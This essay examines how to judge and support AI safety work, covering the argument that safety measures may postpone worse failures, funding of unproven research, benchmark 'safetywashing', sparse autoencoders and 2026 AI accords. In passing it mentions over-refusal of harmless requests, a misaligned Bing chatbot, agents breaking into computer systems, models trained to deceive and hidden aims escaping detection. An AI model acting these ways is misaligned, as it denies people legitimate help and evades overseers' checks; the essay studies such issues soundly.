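In 2023 Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't prevent this failure. They think Microsoft could have made Sydney behave better by training it on human ratings, a method that already existed. But that method might not work on more capable models, and a polite Sydney might have led people to believe that the problem was solved. The failure did little harm and made more people aware of the danger.

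### Postponing a failure until it is worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) build a general argument on a similar thought in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

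Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

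It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. The reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

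"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" considers three replies to its argument that safety measures can make AI disasters worse: optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Showing that safety work makes disasters rarer isn't enough, because a rarer disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The first, bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical off switch, which limits how reliable the safeguard can be. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage requires no such precision. The third, equilibrium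 fluctuation, is that the balance between the power to protect and the power to destroy will swing at random, even if more powerful AI helps to build better safeguards and the two powers grow in step. One bad swing could be enough for a disaster.

These are good reasons to expect some risk every year, but that does not make failure certain. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, failure within 300 years is about 95% likely. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81%. Bottlenecks make failure inevitable only if they stop the yearly risk from falling, and Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate the level at which it would stop.

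Mitigators accept that failure will happen but deny that a later failure has to be worse, because they think its harm can be softened. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same three obstacles: it too depends on fallible people, repairing damage takes more precision than causing it (stopping the ripples in a pond is harder than throwing in the stone), and random lapses do more harm as AI becomes more powerful.

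Mitigation can do harm by changing when failures happen, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure that is sure to happen in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but one that is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average.

But Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the harm they cause. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab as she fell, so providing them could be a great idea. Much real safety work also does both. For example, monitoring that lets a company notice an AI agent breaking into a computer system can prevent some attacks and cut others short.

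Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they also consider everything else that happens. Some think that people would learn more from a bigger failure. Others think that the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe, or that the catastrophe is coming anyway and people should prevent smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the last view with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000.

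Cappelen and colleagues reply to those who hope to learn from failure that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They consider the appeal to benefits too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They answer the claim that catastrophe is coming anyway by pointing out that a superintelligence might ignore people, as people ignore ants. Preventing small accidents might also attract more funding to AI and make the catastrophe come sooner. But they accept that this case is complicated.

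### Which premise to deny

The comparison premise is false for some safety measures. In a LessWrong discussion titled *AI safety*, one reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, which the reader considered the central safety proposal. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues might not object, since they suggest that their argument could support bans on some AI research or limits on hardware. Another reader noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. If so, withholding safety work would do little to keep AI weak.

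The comparison premise is most believable for work that makes a product more useful. Guest and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings, which made GPT-4 more helpful. More people may then have paid for it, leaving OpenAI with more money to train the next model.

The premise that later failures are worse has a more general weakness. The doomed climber's fall ends her climb, but an AI company that has an accident keeps its knowledge and computers and can carry on from roughly where it was. An early failure makes the world safer only if it leads people to stop or become much more careful. Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but their terrorist example fits better here. Saving the village does make the first attack bigger, consistent with the comparison premise, but the overall outcome is still better.

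Suppose an early accident would kill 10,000 people, and a later catastrophe, which would kill a billion, has a 50% chance of happening if nothing changes. A safeguard would prevent the accident and cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Without the safeguard, the accident would happen and might make people stop the dangerous work for good. If there were a 10% chance of that, the chance of catastrophe would be 45%, so the safeguard would be worth having. If there were a 30% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 35%, and the safeguard would do net harm. The break-even point is 20%, and the 10,000 deaths barely affect it.

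Nobody knows how people would react to an accident on that scale. The much smaller incidents of 2026 led to some proposals and delays, but development went on. A disaster that killed thousands would presumably provoke a stronger response, though a permanent halt would also require rival companies and governments to agree.

The premise also fails once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because more power can't then make the outcome much worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that their argument would no longer apply once AI could do the maximum possible harm, although they point out that AI might do worse things than kill people. If there is a maximum, postponing the failure past that point just gives people more years of life.

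The argument only gives us reason to be wary of safeguards that hide small failures without removing their cause. People can get the warning an accident would give without suffering the accident. For example, Microsoft could have published what was wrong with Sydney, explained that its remedy might not work on more capable models, and then fixed the chatbot before releasing it.

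## Judging research that is too young to have results

ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest neural networks to its own standard, so a funder has almost no results to judge it by. Christiano thinks ARC's most ambitious plan has about a 90% chance of failing, but he went back to work on it. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such a choice is reasonable, because many successful theories had more problems than supporting evidence at first.

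### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for example by relying on it to design a bridge. Pursuing it means spending time developing it. Laudan thought scientists should accept whichever approach has solved the most important problems so far, but that they can reasonably pursue a newer one with fewer successes if it is now making faster progress. A scientist can therefore rely on one theory while working on its rival.

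Critics of Laudan's rule for pursuit include von Eckardt (1990), whose *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* discusses whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. One difficulty with the rule is that a programme a few months old has no rate of progress to measure. The distinction between acceptance and pursuit is still useful. A company accepts a safety method when it relies on it to decide that a model is safe to release. A funder who pays for another year of work on the method is only pursuing it, and needs much less evidence.

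The lack of evidence that the method works is therefore a good reason for the company not to rely on it, but a poor reason for the funder to drop it. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they talk about a promising line of research as if it already protected people.

### How long to be patient

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought critics should treat young research programmes leniently. He said a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions that they can change. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that there was another planet. They found Neptune in 1846. Lakatos called a programme progressive when changes to the belt lead to new predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating when the changes only explain away failures after the fact.

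A young research programme nearly always conflicts with some of the evidence, so critics who reject every theory that faces a contrary result would reject the good ones too. Lakatos thought a programme might need decades of work before it predicted anything new.

Paul Feyerabend objected that this advice rules nothing out. A degenerating programme may recover, as the idea that the Earth moves did many centuries after the Greeks first proposed it. If a programme's supporters may wait ten years for a recovery, Lakatos's standards don't stop them from waiting another ten. A fixed time limit would rule some programmes out, but it would be arbitrary, because a programme might recover the day after the limit expired. Both men's essays appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

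Lakatos later replied that scientists may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, and that journals and foundations may meanwhile refuse to support it. This leaves the funder, rather than the researcher, to decide when to stop. Nobody can answer Feyerabend's question of when a programme has lost its last chance of recovering, but a funder only has to judge when the money would do more good elsewhere, which is easier. Agreeing in advance on conditions for ending support is a sensible way to do this, even though any particular date is somewhat arbitrary.

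### Why some people should work on unlikely ideas

Philip Kitcher looked at the problem from the perspective of a whole field. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher suggests that du Toit may have been unreasonable as an individual, but that science was better off because he carried on.

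Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better chance. They all make the rational choice and use X-rays. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem," because only guesswork would have succeeded.

Kitcher works out mathematically when a field should divide its researchers between two methods. Suppose the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people are added. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one of the two methods can work.

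Suppose a field has 20 researchers with *k* = 0.2, a good method with *p* = 50% and a poor one with *p* = 20% (invented figures). If all 20 use the good method, the chance of success is 49%. If 12 use the good method and 8 use the poor one, it is 61%. A thirteenth person on the good method would add little, because the first twelve have already achieved most of what the method can achieve. But a field of four people should put all of them on the good method.

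Researchers who want personal glory may divide themselves between methods better than researchers who simply choose the best one. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some people will then move to the poor method because it is less crowded. In the example above, they stop moving when 17 are using the good method and 3 the poor one, which gives a 57% chance of success. Kitcher concludes that ambition, and even stubbornness, can help a scientific community.

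His argument has limits that matter for AI safety. If a method makes little progress until enough people work on it, spreading a small field across many methods can leave all of them with too few. He also assumes that at most one method can work, which favors splitting. If the poor method could work only where the good one would too, the 12–8 split would lower the chance of success slightly, from 49% to 47%. An unlikely approach therefore deserves a few researchers mainly when it might succeed where the popular ones fail, as Christiano claims ARC's might.

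Philosophers have since argued over the details. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) rejects a model in which every scientist ought to explore new approaches, and argues that some should explore while others follow them.

### What a cheap pilot is worth

A funder can often pay for a pilot study before deciding whether to back a programme that is unlikely to work. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of working, costs 20 and pays 200 if it works. Funding it outright would return 10 on average, for a loss of 10. But a pilot costing 1 would give a positive result for 80% of the programmes that work and 10% of those that fail.

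Out of 1,000 such programmes, 50 would work and 950 would fail. The pilots would give positive results for 40 of the programmes that work and 95 of those that fail. A funder who paid for all 1,000 pilots and then for the 135 programmes with positive results would spend 1,000 + 2,700 = 3,700 and receive 8,000. The average gain would be 4.3 per programme, compared with zero for doing nothing.

A programme with a positive result still has only a 30% chance of working (40 out of 135), so it is well worth funding but too uncertain to rely on.

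The gain depends mostly on how often failing programmes pass the pilot. If 30% of them passed instead of 10%, the average gain would fall to 0.5, and above about 33% the pilot would not be worth running. Failing programmes can easily pass that often when researchers design and judge the demonstration of their own method.

The pilot is also worthless if its result wouldn't change the funder's decision. If the programme had started with a 50% chance of working, it would still have an 18% chance after a negative result. Its expected value would then be 36 (18% of 200), which is more than its cost of 20, so the funder should pay for the programme whatever the pilot showed, and skip the pilot. Someone who asks for more research before deciding should be able to say which result would change their mind.

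### How well experts pick winners

Without a pilot, funders usually ask experts which proposals look best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied this practice at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the world's medical research. They followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, and found that a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The link remained after they accounted for each researcher's earlier record and institution, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names.

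Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed only the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores in the best 20%, and found that the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible because reviewers can tell a weak proposal from a strong one but have trouble ranking the strong ones. The NIH funds roughly one application in five overall, but some of its institutes have set their cut-off near the best-scoring tenth, where the ranking of strong proposals decides who gets the money. Both studies leave out the proposals that the NIH rejected, so they can't show how many good ideas it missed.

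Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a university as an experiment, assigning reviewers to proposals at random and collecting 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The team did not track how the research turned out, so the novel proposals may have deserved some of their lower scores. But a funder who relies on average scores will tend to fund familiar research rather than the spread that Kitcher recommends.

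Even unbiased reviewers will usually overrate the proposal they rank first. Suppose ten proposals are each worth 10, and a reviewer's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average nearly 18. The reviewer chose that proposal partly because the error happened to be in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

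The way to correct for this is to move each estimate towards the average for similar proposals, and to move less reliable estimates further. If the true values of proposals vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, a proposal estimated at 20 in a field averaging 10 is probably worth about 15. Estimates for young research are very unreliable, so they need a large correction. A funder who picked ARC because it had the highest estimated benefit on a long list should expect less than the 0.4 percentage points Christiano estimated, even if his estimate is honest.

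### Checking what a safety score measures

Young research in AI safety often reports progress as a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. The score is useful as early evidence only if work that does nothing for safety would not raise it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was true of the benchmarks then in use.

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a range of ordinary ability tests and combined the results into one capability score per model. They then checked whether each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means exactly the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

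| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
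| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve those scores just by training a bigger model. They recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability.

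A high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, and that safety researchers may do more good on problems that won't. The property can still be important, since truthful answers are better than false ones, whatever produced them. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that misleads people who compare different models may still be useful for comparing one model with and without a particular method.

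Ren and colleagues showed that the tests researchers used for methods of supervising advanced AI mostly measured ability. They also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research, but their data don't support that. The finding is a reason to build better tests, not evidence that the methods would fail.

The 2024 correlations come from models that are now old, but later researchers have confirmed the general concern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, behaved more like a reasoning score. Ren and colleagues had warned about one part of BBQ,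 yet Desai and colleagues found that the BBQ accuracy score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases.

Tests of refusal avoided this problem, but models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. A new safety method that raises the refusal score may only make the model refuse more often, so a fair judge would want to see scores for both kinds of request.

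Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, describe an even easier way to score well on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 tested models on the benchmark's main measure. They also nearly drew a false conclusion themselves. With seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have given a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Early results in AI safety often come from about seven models.

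### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 and 2024

The recent history of sparse autoencoders is a good test of these ideas, because the method attracted a lot of enthusiasm before anyone tested it thoroughly. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and is trained to rebuild each list from just a few of them. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or feature, would correspond to one idea a person could name.

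Anthropic researchers reported readable features in a very small model in October 2023 and in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Researchers hoped this work might one day help with safety by letting people find the features for deception and check whether they were active.

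A fair judge in mid-2024 should have called this method well worth pursuing. It had moved from a toy model to a commercial one within eight months, which is fast progress by Laudan's standard, and it let researchers do something they could not easily do before. But nobody had good grounds to accept it as a safety tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues, notes that the encouraging results on practical tasks from that period each came from one example, with comparisons of varying rigour, and that there were surprisingly few negative results. When a popular young method has almost no published failures, it is more likely that people have not looked for them, or have not published them, than that the method always works.

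The judge should also have asked whether a useless method could have produced readable features. Later evidence suggests that it could have, at least in part. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers scored features from models with randomised weights and, in several settings, got scores similar to those from trained models. A failing programme could therefore too easily pass a pilot based on readability scores. In 2024, researchers could have run a better pilot by comparing the autoencoders with the simplest existing method on a practical task.

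### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison in early 2025. The existing method was a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Autoencoders should have had an advantage when data were scarce or unreliable. They occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these findings as "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had published a few months earlier.

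Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published negative results on autoencoders in 2025, after investing heavily in the method. They reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with difficult safety problems, they should already do something useful that other methods could not. The team chose a task where they expected autoencoders to have an edge, which was detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. They hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

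Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed.

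Smith and colleagues had one success with the autoencoders, whose features revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences but thought they might have found them without autoencoders, given more time.

The team changed course because of more than one experiment. Other groups had reported negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and the few clear successes came mostly from narrow or artificial tasks. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, at least for a while, and turned to other subjects, including models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. The team guessed that the field had put too much effort into autoencoders but said the method still had uses, especially for investigating strange behaviour in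 models.

This was a good decision. It was also better evidence than outside criticism would have been, because the people who ran the test wanted the method to pass. It also partly answers Feyerabend. Smith and colleagues admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, so they did not claim that autoencoders could never recover. They stopped giving the method priority because other work looked better, and they named developments that might bring them back to it, such as real progress on its main weaknesses.

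Their test, detecting harmful requests, didn't cover the special promise of autoencoders, which was to reveal things nobody knew to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for a danger that people have already thought of. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga complains that people went from great excitement in 2024 to saying that the method doesn't work, and calls this an overcorrection. Kantamneni and colleagues made nearly the same distinction as Laudan. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they thought it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of the method, but considered this different from believing that current autoencoders are great.

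A fair judge in 2025 should therefore have advised some researchers to leave and others to stay, since by Kitcher's reasoning a method can have too many researchers and still be worth pursuing.

### The position in 2026

Newer research has made the method's weaknesses clearer. Autoencoders are hard to test on a real model because nobody knows the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they chose themselves. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations, but this result shows that an autoencoder can rebuild data well while missing nearly all the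 right features.

Artificial data may not resemble the inside of a language model, and the results depend a lot on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues' review of 138 studies describes another artificial test, in which one common design found 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. Someone working with a real model would not know which setting was right.

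Direct methods still outperform autoencoders by a wide margin in some practical comparisons. On a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, adjusting the activations directly scored 84.5, while using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap. Other researchers have used autoencoders to improve searches across several languages by removing the features that indicate a text's language.

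Lamsiyah and colleagues think that people disagree about autoencoders partly because they have different goals in mind: finding the true features, describing features accurately, explaining how a model really reaches its answers, or doing something useful. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, researchers can change a model's answer by adjusting a feature, even when the change works through a route the model would not normally use.

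No company should yet treat a clean result from an autoencoder as evidence that a model has no hidden aims, since a tool that can miss nine-tenths of the features in artificial data may also miss the feature that would reveal a hidden aim. Some further research is still worth funding, particularly on finding problems that nobody has labelled. A researcher could hide an unusual behaviour in a model and ask two teams to find it, one with autoencoders and one without. If the team with autoencoders did no better over several trials, the main remaining argument for the method would be much weaker. These trials would cost a funder far less than another large research programme.

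## Choosing what kind of support to give

A proposal can deserve one level of support and not another. For example, a funder can pay for a trial of autoencoders without claiming that the method works. The levels differ in how much the supporter commits and in what other people conclude from the support.

### From private advice to reliance

Private advice requires the least from the person giving it. An expert can spend an afternoon on a draft law without thinking it is a good one, because closing a loophole may help even if the law would be harmful as drafted. The advice creates almost no false comfort while it stays private. That changes if the drafters announce that they "consulted leading experts", so the adviser should agree with them beforehand on whether they may mention the advice.

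Funding a pilot makes sense if the result might change a later decision, even when the full programme would be a bad investment. The grant creates little false comfort if the funder describes it as a test, but more if the recipient advertises it and other funders take it as an endorsement of the proposal.

Someone who works on a proposal gives up whatever else they would have done, so the proposal has to be better than that alternative, not just better than nothing. Outsiders also draw conclusions from where people work. A respected researcher who joins a company's safety team makes the company look safer, even if they joined because they think the company is dangerous.

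A public endorsement should be judged by its own effect, which is much smaller than the proposal's. Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and an endorsement raises its chance of passing by 2 points. The endorsement then lowers the expected risk by 0.02 points. But suppose it also persuades a few legislators that the problem is solved, which makes a stronger law, one that would cut the risk by 5 points, half a point less likely to pass. That raises the expected risk by 0.025 points. On balance, the endorsement increases the risk by 0.005 points, even though the law it supports would reduce it.

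People treat a measure as sufficient when they stop looking for other safeguards, or release a model, because of it. Whether this is justified depends on the risk that remains, not the size of the reduction. A measure that halved a 20% risk would still leave 10%. Underestimating the remaining risk does the most harm in this case, because nobody is working on the next safeguard.

Nobody has to go through these degrees of support in order. For example, a rule requiring companies to report accidents may deserve endorsements from hundreds of people who should not work on it themselves.

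### Opportunity cost

Suppose only four engineers know how to search the records of AI agents for signs of rule-breaking. An industry group asks them to spend a year writing a code of practice for auditors, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They could instead spend the year searching one company's records, which would cut the risk by 0.3 points. The code is better than nothing, but if the engineers write it, the risk will be 0.2 points higher than if they had searched the records.

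Now suppose two lawyers, who could not search the records, could write a slightly worse code worth 0.07 points. The engineers should then search while the lawyers write, for a total of 0.37 points. The engineers can still comment on the draft and sign a letter in its favour, since neither takes much time.

The alternative has to be something the engineers would really do. If the company won't open its records, and the engineers would otherwise take jobs making agents faster, they should write the code. A critic who says a project wastes talent should be able to name the better job and who is offering it.

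### Conditions, and how they fail

A supporter can say what the measure does not cover. Accurate information about such limits removed the crowding out in one of the climate experiments, but it has to reach the audience, and news coverage can leave it out. On 3 December 2026, US officials and six AI companies set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies promised only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The news site HeadTopics retold the story in *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026) and described the safety measures as "not merely voluntary but mandated".

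Readers can easily miss the qualifications in an endorsement. A Senate press release carried by EIN Presswire, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, names 18 groups that support a bill on children's use of chatbots and puts their statements behind a link. A reader who doesn't click can't tell an enthusiastic group from one with serious doubts. The qualifications in endorsements of AI 2040 Plan A could be missed in the same way. Putting the support and its limit in one sentence, such as "this rule would remove about a twentieth of the risk", helps because a journalist who quotes the support then has to quote the limit.

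An expiry date on support forces the supporter to reassess the proposal. This fails if renewal becomes a formality, or if people keep citing the endorsement after it expires. It is safer for support to lapse unless the supporter publishes a reason to renew it. Putting an expiry date in the law itself is riskier, because a useful law may lapse during an unrelated dispute in the legislature.

The supporter can also name a result that would end their support. It must be precise, because a condition such as "if the companies act in bad faith" will never clearly be met. Even then, the supporter may delay withdrawing for years, because withdrawing means admitting a mistake, annoying allies and perhaps losing access to officials, while each extra month of supporting a failing measure does only a little harm. Supporters with money or careers at stake, such as an auditor who earns fees under an agreement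 or a charity whose grant depends on it, have a further reason to wait. At the start, the supporter should therefore name someone with no stake in the measure to decide whether the result has occurred.

The last condition is to make no promise to oppose stronger measures. Few people would sign such a promise openly, but the measure itself can contain one. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on AI companies to take reasonable precautions, with government auditors to check. Part of the same package would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, so anyone who endorsed the whole package would have endorsed that too. People can also come to oppose stronger measures out of habit, if they spend a year defending a compromise and start to see its critics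 as opponents.

### The case for refusing

One reason to refuse a weak measure is to get a better one. On 30 September 2026, Senate Democrats blocked a bill meant to stop data centres from raising other people's electricity costs. The bill, which the House had passed 417 to 3, would have required regulators only to consider charging data centres for the grid upgrades they need. Its sponsor, Jon Husted, called it "the only game in town" (Associated Press, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*, 2026). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, replied, "They want it optional, which means zero" (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

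An optional charge is worth nothing only if no regulator would adopt it. If a fifth of regulators would have adopted the charge, the bill was worth a fifth of a mandatory one. In that case, refusing the bill made sense only if passing it would have reduced the chances of a mandatory law, and those chances were otherwise above 20%. Both parties also had other motives, since Husted was in a close race for re-election and a success would have helped him.

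The Democrats had leverage because the Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes and got four. A charity whose name would be one of fifty on a letter has almost none, because the measure will go ahead without it. Refusing can also leave the refuser with nothing. Two weeks earlier, Senator John Kennedy had tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy turned this down because he thought another study might cause more delay. He may have been right about studies, but refusing the committee did not unblock his bill.

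The argument from honesty is that endorsing a proposal you think is inadequate can mislead people about your views, whatever it does to your leverage. If Yudkowsky signed a statement in favour of a modest safety standard, readers would assume he thought it dealt with a good part of the problem, when he thinks most proposals avoid the hard part. On this view, people should say what they believe and let others compromise.

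But refusing support can also mislead people, because readers will think a measure does harm if someone who considers it better than nothing publicly rejects it. An honest critic gives their whole opinion, including the points in the measure's favor. If they can only sign or not sign, that may mean declining and publishing a separate statement. There they should explain what change would win their support, so the drafters know what to revise.

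### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, President Trump published a one-page agreement on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the phrase in the agreement's title does not refer to machines cleverer than people. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

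The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

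Even the strength of the promise is unclear. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the text lists what companies "should" do and has no legal force, though it ends with the signatories committing to do it. They face no penalty for breaking their word and need not publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method.

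The people who signed the accord reacted most warmly. Google's Sundar Pichai called it "historic and consequential", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, found it "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI law, noted that the text leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, and the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that the companies no longer mentioned slowing down, which several of their leaders had called for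 two weeks earlier.

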